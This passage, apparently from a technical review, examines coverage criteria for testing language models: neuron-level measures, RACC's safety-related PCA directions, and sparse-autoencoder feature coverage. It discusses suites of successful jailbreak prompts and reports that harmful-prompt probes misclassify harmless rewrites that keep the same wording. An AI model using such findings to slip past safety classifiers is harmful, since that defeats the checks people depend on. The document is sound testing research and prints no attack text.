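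Xie and colleagues ordered individual prompts by their LeCov scores and compared the results with random order and three methods based on the model's confidence. No criterion was reliably best. On Llama-2-7B, likelihood coverage had the lowest error on TruthfulQA, at 0.41, but on another set of questions its error was about 0.7, compared with about 0.6 for random order. On toxic text with Vicuna, all three neuron criteria did worse than random order. Xie and colleagues do not define the quantity whose error they report, so it is hard to judge how much the better scores matter in practice.

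### Is a measure of variety enough?

The comparisons at equal size support the defense of coverage first made for image networks, that it is a useful measure of variety. A tester who can label only a few thousand texts, for example, should choose texts that differ from one another. Ren and colleagues recommend using coverage to choose balanced samples for labeling or fine-tuning, and their data show that most of the criteria can distinguish a varied suite from a repetitive one.

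But the suites in those comparisons were extreme, and as with the recurrent networks, a tester could see the difference without looking inside the model. Coverage would be more useful if it revealed gaps that are hard to see in the text, such as two topics that look different to a reader but produce nearly the same activations. Ren and colleagues did not compare coverage with measures of variety based on the text alone, so the benefit of looking inside the model is still unknown.

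The further claim that varied suites find more kinds of failure is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it. The model correctly classified all the originals in the variety comparison and all the texts in the class-balance comparison. None of the four evaluations of transformers reports a direct test, which would compare coverage and failures across random suites of the same size. This test is also missing for recurrent networks.

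### The scale of the tested models

The largest model in these evaluations is Gemma-2-27B, which Zhou and colleagues tested. LeCov was tested on models with up to 13 billion parameters, and Ren and colleagues used models with up to 7 billion. BERT and RoBERTa, used in the main MNCover experiments, have 110 million and 125 million parameters. Newer models have replaced all of them. In *RACC*, Wei and colleagues describe modern language models as having hundreds of billions of parameters. Even a model with 200 billion would be more than seven times as large as Gemma-2-27B and almost 29 times as large as the largest model in Ren and colleagues' comparison of errors with noise.

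Ren and colleagues argue that model size made little difference within the range they tested. In the classification tests of variety, coverage ranked the suites as expected in 8 of 11 cases for BERT, 9 of 11 for T5 (220 million parameters) and 9 of 11 for Llama-2 (7 billion). But these models also differ in design and training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The results are also weak evidence about models many times larger than Llama-2.

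The resources such tests need may limit their use before their accuracy does. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts, or about 650 megabytes per prompt. Ren and colleagues suggest measuring a representative subset of the internal values when testing very large models, but they leave how to choose that subset to future work.

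## Can coverage be restricted to safety-related directions?

Most of a language model's neuron activity has nothing to do with safety. Adding a recipe request to a suite of harmful prompts may activate neurons the suite had not covered, which raises neuron coverage without testing whether the model refuses dangerous requests. RACC, which Wei and colleagues first released in 2026 as RACA, counts only the directions along which the hidden states for a sample of harmful prompts vary.

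A direction is a weighted combination of all the neuron activations in a hidden state. It may represent a concept such as deception better than any single neuron does.

### From harmful prompts to directions

The tester starts with a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts, runs them through the model and records the hidden states in layers 15 to 18, near the middle of a 32-layer model. As in DeepStellar, principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the main directions of variation, here 64 of them. In Llama-2-7B, this reduces 4,096 numbers per layer to 64. If h(x) is the hidden state for prompt *x* and v_j is direction *j*, the prompt's score on that direction is

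f_j(x) = h(x) · v_j

RACC averages its results over the four layers.

RACC builds on *Representation Engineering* (2023), which applies PCA to the differences between the hidden states of paired prompts. This subtraction removes much of what the two prompts have in common. Labels then determine which end of the resulting direction represents the concept. RACC uses only harmful prompts and does not pair them.

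PCA normally subtracts the average before finding the directions of greatest variation. If the model represented "this request is harmful" in the same way for every calibration prompt, PCA would remove that signal and keep whatever distinguishes the prompts from one another, such as topic, length or wording. The sign of a PCA direction is also arbitrary, so without labels to set it, a rule that counts only high positive scores could miss prompts with large negative scores.

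### Six criteria

Three of the criteria treat each direction separately. Safety feature coverage (SFC) is the share of directions on which at least one test scores above a threshold ε, set at 5:

SFC(T) = (directions with f_j(x) > ε for some x in T) / 64

Top-k coverage (TKFC) is the share of directions that score among the *k* highest for at least one test, with *k* = 2. Intensity coverage (FIC) divides each direction's range into ten sections and counts the sections that the tests hit, much as KMNC does for neurons.

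The other three criteria concern combinations. Pairwise coverage (PCC) counts pairs of directions that the same test activates together, using a lower threshold of 2.5:

PCC(T) = (pairs i, j with f_i(x) > 2.5 and f_j(x) > 2.5 for the same x in T) / (64 × 63 / 2)

For cluster coverage (SCC), the tester groups the calibration prompts into 32 clusters according to their scores, then assigns each test to the cluster with the nearest center:

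SCC(T) = (clusters with at least one test) / 32

Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) is based on tests that lie more than a distance of δ = 8 from the nearest cluster center. The formula in the first release divides by the number of tests, so scores could fall as prompts are added. The reported scores never do, so the experiments probably used the share of clusters that have such a test instead.

Suppose a simplified version has four directions and five clusters. The test suite contains prompts A, B and C, and the tester is considering adding D or E.

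| Prompt | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 3 | Direction 4 | Nearest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| D (new harmful request) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| E (recipe request) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The first three prompts score above 5 on directions 1 and 2, so SFC is 2/4. Prompt A activates directions 1 and 2 together, and prompt B activates 1 and 3, so PCC is 2/6. SCC is 2/5. Adding prompt D raises SFC to 3/4, PCC to 3/6 and SCC to 3/5. A paraphrase of A with nearly the same direction scores would add no coverage.

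The recipe request doesn't raise SFC or PCC. It does raise SCC, because every prompt has a nearest cluster, even if it is far from all of them. TKFC has the same weakness, since every prompt has two highest-scoring directions. Whether these criteria ignore harmless prompts therefore depends on where they fall.

### The controlled test

Wei and colleagues tested RACC on three models of about 7 billion parameters: Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5. They took harmful prompts from two benchmarks, SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and ORBench-Toxic, which has thousands in 10 categories. The starting suites seem to have contained 200 prompts, with 50 added or replaced. (On Qwen, a criterion that counts distinct activation patterns found exactly 200 and rose by exactly 25 percent.)

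The additions were ordinary harmful prompts, paraphrases of prompts already in the suite, benign prompts from Alpaca (a collection of everyday instructions), or successful attack prompts (benchmark prompts that the model answered instead of refusing). The successful attack prompts are therefore actual failures, unlike altered inputs used as substitutes for failures.

For comparison, the researchers used five neuron-level criteria with settings recommended by Zhou and colleagues. They considered other neuron-level criteria impractical at this scale, although Ren and colleagues computed several of them on a Llama model of the same size. The table shows the first release's average changes in coverage relative to the starting suite. The RACC score averages the changes in its six criteria, and the neuron-level score averages the changes in the five comparison criteria.

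| Change to the suite | SorryBench: RACC | SorryBench: neuron-level | ORBench: RACC | ORBench: neuron-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add ordinary harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Add paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Add benign prompts | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Add successful attack prompts | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Replace some with paraphrases | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
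| Replace some with benign prompts | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Replace some with successful attack prompts | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

The clearest result came from adding benign prompts to the SorryBench suite, which raised the neuron-level score by 21.56 percent but the RACC score by only 0.76 percent. Replacing harmful prompts with benign ones lowered the RACC score and raised the neuron-level score, so suite size cannot explain the difference.

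The neuron-level average combines very different results. Neuron coverage (NC) was already about 99 percent and rose by only 0.56 percent, while the number of distinct patterns of most-active neurons rose by 40.88 percent. Top-k neuron coverage rose by 27.97 percent, but from a starting value of about 1 percent. Still, a tester who used these criteria to choose safety tests would often prefer everyday instructions to harmful requests, which is reasonable for a measure of general variety but poor for a safety test.

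RACC coverage also increased less with paraphrases than with new harmful prompts, although the difference was smaller on ORBench, where paraphrases raised TKFC by 15.36 percent and new harmful prompts raised it by 15.19 percent.

### Do attack prompts raise coverage more than ordinary ones?

The evidence on successful attack prompts is much weaker. On ORBench, these prompts raised the RACC score 1.62 times as much as ordinary harmful prompts did, and the neuron-level score 1.63 times as much. RACC's advantage there came from its insensitivity to benign prompts and paraphrases rather than from a larger relative increase for attacks. On SorryBench, the ratios were 1.32 for RACC and 1.10 for the neuron-level criteria.

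Results for individual criteria are less consistent than the averages. The table compares the increases in coverage from ordinary harmful prompts and from successful attack prompts on SorryBench. The last two columns show the results for the default settings from the revised paper's tests of different settings on Vicuna.

| Criterion | Three models: ordinary | Attack | Vicuna, first release: ordinary | Attack | Vicuna, revised: ordinary | Attack |
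|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFC | 5.18% | 5.01% | 9.51% | 4.59% | 3.24% | 0.00% |
| TKFC | 7.80% | 11.86% | 6.60% | 6.52% | 6.65% | 4.30% |
| FIC | 4.00% | 4.88% | 5.07% | 3.73% | 4.44% | 0.86% |
| SCC | 5.97% | 7.26% | 3.57% | 5.36% | 12.22% | 7.09% |
| PCC | 6.03% | 6.88% | 12.71% | 10.43% | 9.80% | 1.60% |
| CBC | 5.95% | 10.13% | 8.26% | 15.16% | 8.69% | 13.32% |

SFC is the most direct measure of how many safety-related directions a suite activates. Averaged over the three models, ordinary harmful prompts raised it slightly more than successful attacks did. On Vicuna, the ordinary prompts scored higher on four of the six criteria in the first release and on five in the revised version.

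The revised paper's text says that adding attack prompts consistently raises coverage more than adding ordinary harmful prompts, but its tables mostly show the opposite. The tables cover 36 combinations of criterion and setting on Vicuna across both benchmarks, not counting automatically chosen settings. Adding attack prompts raised coverage less than adding ordinary harmful prompts in 29 combinations, more in four and equally in three. Yet replacing part of the suite with attack prompts raised coverage in 30 of the 36. The two results are hard to reconcile, since prompts that raise coverage when they replace part of a suite should also raise it more than ordinary harmful prompts when added.

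Random variation may account for some of this disagreement. Between them, the two releases report three sets of results for nominally the same default set-up on Vicuna and SorryBench. Attack prompts raised the RACC score by 10.20, 7.63 and 7.94 percent, while ordinary harmful prompts raised it by 5.76, 7.62 and 7.65 percent. Only the first comparison shows a clearly larger increase from attack prompts. The increase from benign prompts also varied, from 0.22 to 5.01 percent, but it was smaller than the increase from ordinary harmful prompts every time.

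### Choosing and sampling prompts

Wei and colleagues also used coverage to decide which new prompts to run. In the first application, which they call test suite prioritization, the candidates were 50 percent new harmful prompts, 40 percent paraphrases and 10 percent benign prompts. The program kept each candidate that raised coverage by more than a set amount.

On SorryBench, new harmful prompts made up 70 percent of the candidates that RACC kept but 39 percent of those that the neuron-level score kept. Random selection would give about 50 percent, so the neuron-level filter was worse than chance. On ORBench, the figures were 67 percent for RACC and 50 percent for the neuron-level score. These percentages do not measure how many useful prompts each filter discarded, which matters to a tester who wants a smaller suite that still finds the same problems.

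In the second application, the program sampled from a pool split evenly between successful and failed attack prompts. On SorryBench, 83 percent of the prompts that RACC selected were successful, compared with 53 percent for the neuron-level score. On ORBench, the figures were 71 and 47 percent. Results for RACC's combined score varied by model, from 100 percent successful prompts on Qwen with SorryBench to 63 percent on Llama-2.

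This is the best evidence that RACC can help find failures, but the calibration set gives it an advantage. Wei and colleagues took the calibration prompts from the same benchmark as the tests and gave priority to successful attack prompts. RACC therefore had examples of successful attacks that the neuron-level criteria lacked. A simple classifier trained on the same 100 prompts would be a fairer baseline. If it did as well, the benefit would come from the labeled examples rather than from measuring coverage.

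### Are the directions about safety?

In a case study in the revised paper, Wei and colleagues examined the directions that RACC found for Vicuna on ORBench. They looked at the highest-scoring prompts for five of the first ten directions and associated the directions with deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, weapons and self-harm. The top prompts for the deception direction came from two benchmark categories, "harmful" and "unethical", so a direction can group related requests that the benchmark labels separately. In one cluster, 17 of the 20 prompts were about harassment, which suggests that cluster coverage can reveal when a test suite concentrates on one kind of harm.

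But a direction can track a topic without tracking harm. The prompt that raised pairwise coverage most was a harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 directions and therefore 276 pairs, about 14 percent of the total. One of the top prompts for the sexual-content direction was a request to explain sexual harassment and its implications. A safety test might reasonably include such questions to check that the model doesn't refuse them, but they don't test whether it refuses harmful requests.

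PCA picks the directions along which the data vary most and requires them to be at right angles to each other, whereas real concepts may overlap. Five readable examples from the first ten directions are also weak evidence about the remaining 54. One direction may also dominate the rest. When Wei and colleagues set *k* to 1 on Vicuna, TKFC stayed at 1.56 percent, or one direction out of 64, whatever prompts they added or substituted, apparently because the same direction scored highest for every prompt. Another option is to count features from sparse autoencoders.

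Other work suggests that the directions may partly reflect wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states to recognize harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe classified 99.5 percent of test prompts correctly when they came from the same datasets as its training data, but it recognized only 41.7 percent of harmful prompts from a dataset not used in training.

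The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts with harmless content but kept the sentence structure, for example turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. A probe trained on the original prompts classified only 20.6 percent of these rewrites as harmless. When they also changed the phrasing, the figure rose to 96.0 percent. In a PCA plot, harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites fell close together.

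This suggests that Alpaca is an easy test for RACC. Everyday instructions differ from harmful requests in wording as well as in harm, so RACC could ignore them for either reason. Harmless rewrites would be a much harder test, because they have the form of harmful requests. The limitation may lie more in the method than in the model, because Llama-3.1-8B correctly classified 99.8 percent of the harmful prompts in one benchmark when asked directly whether they were safe.

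Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether models have separate safety directions at all. They compared hidden states from mathematics problems and two collections of harmful prompts, using Llama and Qwen models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each collection, they found the main directions of variation, then measured the overlap between two sets of directions on a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (one set contained in the other):

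overlap = (sum of squared dot products between the two sets) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

The directions activated by mathematics problems and by harmful prompts overlapped more than random directions would. In some cases, they overlapped more than the directions activated by the two collections of harmful prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that harmful prompts do not activate a distinct set of directions.

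RACC's directions do not have to be exclusive to harmful prompts, however, because benign prompts may vary along the same directions and still stay below the thresholds, as the Alpaca results suggest they usually do. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured later layers than RACC uses, and took the hidden state at the last generated token. Their results therefore weaken the claim that RACC isolates safety-related directions, but do not show that its scores are useless for comparing suites of harmful prompts.

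### Harms missing from the calibration set

The calibration set determines what RACC can count, which is a more serious problem for measuring test adequacy. If none of the 100 prompts concerns a particular harm, the 64 directions may not respond to that harm. Tests of it would then add little coverage, and a tester might discard them as redundant. A suite could also score highly without testing that harm at all.

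Even on SorryBench, 100 prompts divided equally among 44 categories would give only two or three per category. Prioritizing successful attacks makes the split less even, because categories that the model usually refuses supply fewer of them. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that RACC inherits any labeling errors or missing harm categories from its benchmarks.

Their main reply is a series of robustness checks. With smaller calibration sets on Vicuna and SorryBench, the RACC score changed as follows:

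| Calibration prompts | Ordinary harmful prompts added | Attack prompts added | Benign prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +1.71% | +0.73% | +0.06% |
| 20 | +3.70% | +4.56% | +2.23% |
| 50 | +6.04% | +8.31% | +1.13% |
| 100 | +5.76% | +10.20% | +0.22% |

Ten calibration prompts were too few to give attack prompts an advantage, which is unsurprising because PCA can find at most nine directions of variation among ten points. Twenty were enough to produce the expected order. This suggests that RACC does not need a large calibration set, but the smaller sets came from the same benchmark as the tests. A stronger check would be to calibrate RACC on one benchmark and test it on another, or to leave a whole category of harm out of the calibration set and see whether tests of that harm raise coverage.

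Changing the number of directions from 16 to 128 mostly preserved the expected order. On Vicuna-13B, attack prompts raised the RACC score on SorryBench by 7.88 percent and ordinary harmful prompts by 1.40 percent, a larger advantage for attack prompts than on the 7-billion-parameter version. Benign prompts raised the RACC score by 0.38 percent and the neuron-level score by 26.47 percent.

The choice of thresholds matters more. With the same settings, the starting SorryBench suites had an SFC of 53 percent on Vicuna, 49 percent on Llama-2 and 99 percent on Qwen. PCC on Qwen was also already about 100 percent, so neither score could distinguish a better suite from the original. Wei and colleagues propose setting the parameters automatically from the calibration prompts. For example, the SFC threshold would be the 90th percentile of the absolute calibration scores.

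For a calibration set of *n* prompts, the automatic method uses √n sections for FIC and √(10n) clusters for SCC, both rounded up. With 100 prompts, this gives 10 sections and 32 clusters, the same as the manual defaults. The automatic and manual results for these two criteria therefore have to match, so their agreement is not separate evidence of robustness.

The tested models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues leave much larger models as an open question. Computing time should be less of an obstacle for RACC than for many neuron-level criteria, since RACC needs only an ordinary run of the model and 64 scores for each of four layers.

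## How are sparse-autoencoder features counted as coverage?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activations using a dictionary of thousands or millions of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. Unlike RACC's directions, these need not be at right angles to one another. Researchers call them features, and many match a concept people can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

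Feature coverage is the share of a chosen set of SAE features that a test suite activates. Its main advantage is that a tester can understand a list of uncovered features much more easily than a list of uncovered neurons, which means little to anyone. Three recent methods count features in roughly this way, although they were designed for benchmarks and training data.

### Why neurons make poor units

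Harel-Canada and colleagues showed neurons in image models that respond to cats, foxes and cars. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) work from the superposition hypothesis, which explains such mixtures. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. Each concept then involves many neurons, which also take part in representing many other concepts.

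Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts. Its activations are (1, 0) for sport, (−0.5, 0.87) for law and (−0.5, −0.87) for medicine. With a threshold of 0.5, one prompt about sport and one about law cover both neurons, so neuron coverage is 100 percent and a prompt about medicine would not increase it. With an SAE that has one feature for each direction, the same two prompts cover only 2/3 of the features, and the missing feature is medicine.

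### How training produces the features

The SAE takes a hidden state *x*, a list of *d* numbers from one token at one layer, and turns it into a list *z* of *n* feature activations, where *n* is much larger than *d*. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version as

z = ReLU(W_enc · (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

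x̂ = W_dec · z + b_pre

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the matrices W and the vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. Training minimizes

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of z_j over all features)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, an L1 penalty, adds to the loss for every active feature, so the SAE learns to use few of them. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues multiply each z_j in the penalty by the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by making activations small and directions long.

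The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain. If one feature of length 1 should have activation *a*, the loss is smallest when its activation is *a* − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, an activation of 1.0 becomes 0.8, and any activation below 0.2 becomes zero and is not counted as coverage.

Gao and colleagues avoid this with a top-k SAE, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero:

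z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b_pre))

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

The penalty is no longer needed because *k* fixes the number of active features. With *k* = 2, the values 3.1, 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9 become 3.1, 0, 1.4 and 0. Whether a feature counts as active therefore depends on the other features' values. The feature with value 0.9 would be active on a token where the other values were lower.

Some features stop activating during training. Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both call a feature dead if it has not activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton et al. trained three dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which 2, 35 and 65 percent were dead. Gao et al. added a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the live ones, and only 7 percent of the features in their 16-million-feature dictionary for GPT-4 were dead. Dead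 features limit coverage, so a tester who counted every feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary could hardly get above 35 percent.

### Three ways of counting

The general form resembles neuron coverage. If *F* is the chosen set of features and a_j(x) is the activation of feature *j* on prompt *x*, then

feature coverage = (features in F with a_j(x) > δ for some x in T) / |F|

The tester has to choose *F*, the threshold δ and how to combine a feature's values on different tokens into one a_j(x). The three methods make these choices differently.

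**The benchmark's own features.** *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that the Qwen Team released for seven of its own models, comes with a method for finding redundant questions in a benchmark. The features of one prompt are those active at its last token, and the features of a benchmark *D* are those active on at least one of its prompts:

F(x) = the set of features with z_j > 0 at the last token of x

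F(D) = the union of F(x) over all x in D

The method then measures how fast this set grows. For a random subset *S* of *n* prompts, the expected coverage is

c_n = average of |F(S)| / |F(D)|

A curve that rises steeply and then flattens means that most prompts repeat features the others already activate. The Qwen Team turns the curve for all *N* prompts into a redundancy score:

redundancy = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / |F(D)|

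The last division accounts for how many different features a benchmark activates. If two benchmarks of the same size have the same curve, but the first activates 2,000 features and the second 1,000, the first gets half the second's redundancy score.

The full set here is F(D), so the whole benchmark always scores 100 percent. The curve can reveal repetition but not what the benchmark leaves out. For that, *Qwen-Scope* has a separate measure of how much of one benchmark's features another benchmark covers:

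overlap(D_1, D_2) = |F(D_1) ∩ F(D_2)| / |F(D_1)|

This measure has the same form as DeepStellar's basic state coverage, with D_1 in place of the training data. For example, the competition problems in MATH activate 63 percent of the features that the school problems in GSM8K activate, while GSM8K activates 10 percent of MATH's features. Since both percentages count the same shared features, MATH must activate about 6.3 times as many features as GSM8K.

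**The whole dictionary.** Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, measure how strongly a benchmark activates each feature, which they call a concept. They first average over the tokens of each prompt, so that long prompts do not dominate:

s_c(x) = (sum of concept c's activations over all tokens of x) / (number of tokens in x)

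They add up s_c(x) over the prompts in benchmark *b* and compare the total with that of the average concept:

χ(b, c) = (total for concept c) / (average total over all concepts in the dictionary)

A score of 1 means that the benchmark activates the concept as much as the average one. The score for a collection of benchmarks is the mean of their χ scores, unweighted by benchmark size. Bohacek and colleagues call a concept missing if this mean is below a threshold printed as e^−5, or about 0.007. They call the lowest tenth of the remaining concepts underrepresented and the highest tenth overrepresented.

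These last two labels are relative. A tenth of the remaining concepts will be labeled underrepresented in any collection, however thorough. The scores, like NLC, can also fall when tests are added. If a concept scores 0.01 and new prompts on other subjects double the average total, its score drops to 0.005 and it is labeled missing, even though every prompt that activates it is still in the collection.

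**Features relevant to a task.** Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, wanted more varied training data for tasks such as detecting toxic requests. Their feature activation coverage (FAC) uses the highest activation of a feature on any token of a text, and counts the feature if that value exceeds δ. A language model looks at the ten passages that activate each feature most and judges whether the feature is relevant. It accepted a feature for questions about robbery, for example, but rejected one that responds to the word "According". Li and colleagues also collect a large body of reference text for the task, and define

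FAC = (relevant features active in the dataset) / (relevant features active in the reference text)

Like DeepCruiser's input space coverage, FAC as written can exceed 100 percent, unless the tester counts only features active in both the dataset and the reference text. A feature that is active in the reference text but not in the dataset is a missing feature, and Li and colleagues write new training examples to activate it.

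The choice of which concepts make up the full set can affect a coverage score more than the tests do. Bohacek and colleagues used the whole dictionary for their main results because filtering could bias the results, but they acknowledge that it includes low-quality and near-duplicate concepts. They also had a language model judge which concepts were relevant to each benchmark. In a dictionary of about 16,000 concepts, the share judged relevant ranged from 8.2 percent for WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 53.1 percent for Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions. A test suite that covered every concept relevant to WinoGrande and no others would therefore score 8.2 percent against the whole dictionary and 100 percent against the relevant concepts.

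### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has ten features. Prompt 1 activates features 1, 4 and 7 at its last token, prompt 2 activates 1, 4 and 8, and prompt 3 activates 2, 4 and 9. Together they activate six of the ten features (1, 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9), so coverage is 60 percent.

Qwen-Scope's curve is relative to these six features. Each prompt activates three of them. Prompts 1 and 2 together activate four, and each of the other two pairs activates five.

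| Prompts | Features activated on average | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.00 |

The redundancy score is (0.50 + 0.78 + 1.00) / 6, or about 0.38. Adding an exact copy of prompt 1 leaves dictionary coverage at 60 percent but raises the redundancy score to about 0.52.

If every active feature has an average activation of 1 over the tokens of the prompt, the totals in the Competency Gaps formula are 3 for feature 4, 2 for feature 1, 1 each for features 2, 7, 8 and 9, and 0 for the rest. The average total over all ten features is 0.9. Dividing each total by this average gives scores of 3.3 for feature 4, 2.2 for feature 1, and 1.1 each for features 2, 7, 8 and 9. Features 3, 5, 6 and 10 are missing.

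Suppose features 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 are relevant to the task, and the reference text activates 1, 2, 3 and 9. If the prompts activate 1, 2 and 9, FAC is 3/4, or 75 percent, and feature 3 is the next to target. If the reference text had activated only features 1 and 2, the printed formula would give 3/2, or 150 percent.

### Threshold and tokens

The example used only the last token. Suppose prompt 1 has ten tokens and also activates features 3 and 5 on earlier tokens. The table shows the three ways of combining its tokens. The last two rows give dictionary coverage for all three prompts, assuming that prompts 2 and 3 activate the same features under every setting.

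| Feature | Activation in prompt 1 | Last token | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 on every token | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 on one earlier token | 0 | 0.8 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 on the last token | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 on two earlier tokens | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 5.0 on the last token | 5.0 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Coverage, δ = 0 | | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| Coverage, δ = 1 | | 60% | 50% | 70% |

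When δ is 0, the average and the maximum give the same result because SAE activations are never negative. They differ only with a higher threshold, where averaging drops feature 3.

*Qwen-Scope* uses the last token for benchmarks and the maximum across tokens for detecting toxic text. The last token suits a question that the model is about to answer, but the feature for a slur in the middle of a comment may no longer be active at the end. The maximum favors long prompts, as it does with neurons. With *k* = 50, a prompt activates at most 50 features at its last token, but a 200-token prompt could activate as many as 10,000 across all its tokens.

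The limit of 50 features per prompt also makes coverage depend on suite size. Qwen3-8B's SAEs have 65,536 features in each layer, so a suite needs at least 1,311 prompts to cover all the features in one layer, even if no two prompts share a feature.

A threshold of 0 also counts weak activations, which may mean little. Templeton and colleagues found that nearly all the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. A prompt about another landmark could therefore count as a test of the model's knowledge of the bridge.

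Raising δ can only lower coverage of a fixed dictionary, but it may raise or lower FAC, because the same threshold applies to the reference text. Li and colleagues tried six thresholds from 0 to 4 and found fewer missing features at higher thresholds, although the number hardly changed between 1 and 2. A stricter threshold also removes features from the list the data should cover, so fewer missing features did not mean better data.

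A single threshold also does not suit every model. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025) found that SAE activations differ in scale between model families. When amplifying features during text generation, they scaled the amount by each SAE's average nonzero activation. A tester could scale δ in the same way. If this average is 2 in one SAE and 10 in another, a threshold of 1 in the first corresponds to 5 in the second.

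### Layer and dictionary size

Each SAE describes the activations at one place in the model. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle layer, where they expected abstract features, and Gao and colleagues chose a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. Bohacek and colleagues used layer 19 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model because the available SAE was trained on that layer. They left the effect of layer choice to future work.

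*Qwen-Scope* provides an SAE for every layer, which gives about 2.4 million features for the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Many of these features probably describe the same concept at successive layers, so counting all of them would give extra weight to concepts that persist through many layers. However, Li and colleagues warn that the features of a single layer may be insufficient for complex reasoning that depends on several layers.

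A larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which can raise or lower coverage. In the worked example, suppose a larger SAE replaces feature 4, "cooking", with separate features for baking, frying and grilling, bringing the total to 12 features. If all three prompts are about baking, they cover 6 of the 12, or 50 percent. If each is about a different method, they cover 8, or 67 percent. The smaller dictionary gives both sets of prompts the same coverage.

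Coverage also depends on the top-k setting. For each of two models, *Qwen-Scope* offers a dictionary of 32,768 features with *k* = 50 and another of 131,072 features with *k* = 100. One token can activate at most 0.15 percent of the smaller dictionary and 0.08 percent of the larger one, so the same prompts will tend to score lower on the larger dictionary.

Bohacek and colleagues compared a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 concepts with a Llama dictionary of about 65,000. The two led to similar themes but different lists. For example, "Explaining time requirements and duration" in the Llama dictionary corresponded to the broader "Dates and numeric sequences" in Gemma's. Even two SAEs of the same size can differ. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose's finding that SAEs trained from different random starting values share only 30 percent of their features. A coverage score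 is therefore meaningful only for a named dictionary.

### Writing a prompt for an uncovered feature

Once a tester knows which features are uncovered, the simplest way to cover one is to ask a language model for text that matches the feature's description. Li and colleagues first generate a few candidates, run them through the model and SAE, and pick one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly. They then show the generator both examples, ask for more text like the stronger one, and keep only results that activate the feature above δ. This two-step method worked better than asking once, and it needs no gradients.

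The weakness of relying on a feature's description is that the description may be wrong. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of activating 205 features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It selected features that differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. One feature responded mostly to the digit "1", but its published description misled GPT-4o into writing text on the wrong subject.

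The alternative is to search for the text directly. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) starts with a piece of text and uses gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would most increase the feature's activation. It tries the best candidates and keeps the versions that score highest on

score = (activation of the feature) + λ × (average log-probability of the tokens)

The second term rewards fluent text, and a larger λ gives that term more weight. (The printed formula gives the term the opposite sign, which would reward unlikely text.) Because EPO changes one token at a time, it can get stuck when only changing several words at once would help. Graham and colleagues therefore tested two additions. In one, GPT-4o proposes new versions of the text every 50 rounds. In the other, a second model rewrites the text every 15 rounds but keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature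 most, along with some randomly chosen ones.

The comparison used the highest activation each method reached while keeping the text within a set range of fluency. The version with rewriting reached a higher activation than GPT-4o on 98.6 percent of the features, although GPT-4o had the description and strongly activating examples. The rewriting version also exceeded the examples, which came from a large collection of text, on 96.9 percent of the features.

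However, a tester only needs an activation above δ, not the highest one. ContextBench does not report how often GPT-4o's text would have passed such a threshold, so prompting may be enough for many features. A practical procedure would be to prompt first and use gradient search only for features that remain uncovered. Graham and colleagues excluded features that activate on fewer than 0.001 percent of tokens, and these features are likely to be among the hardest to reach.

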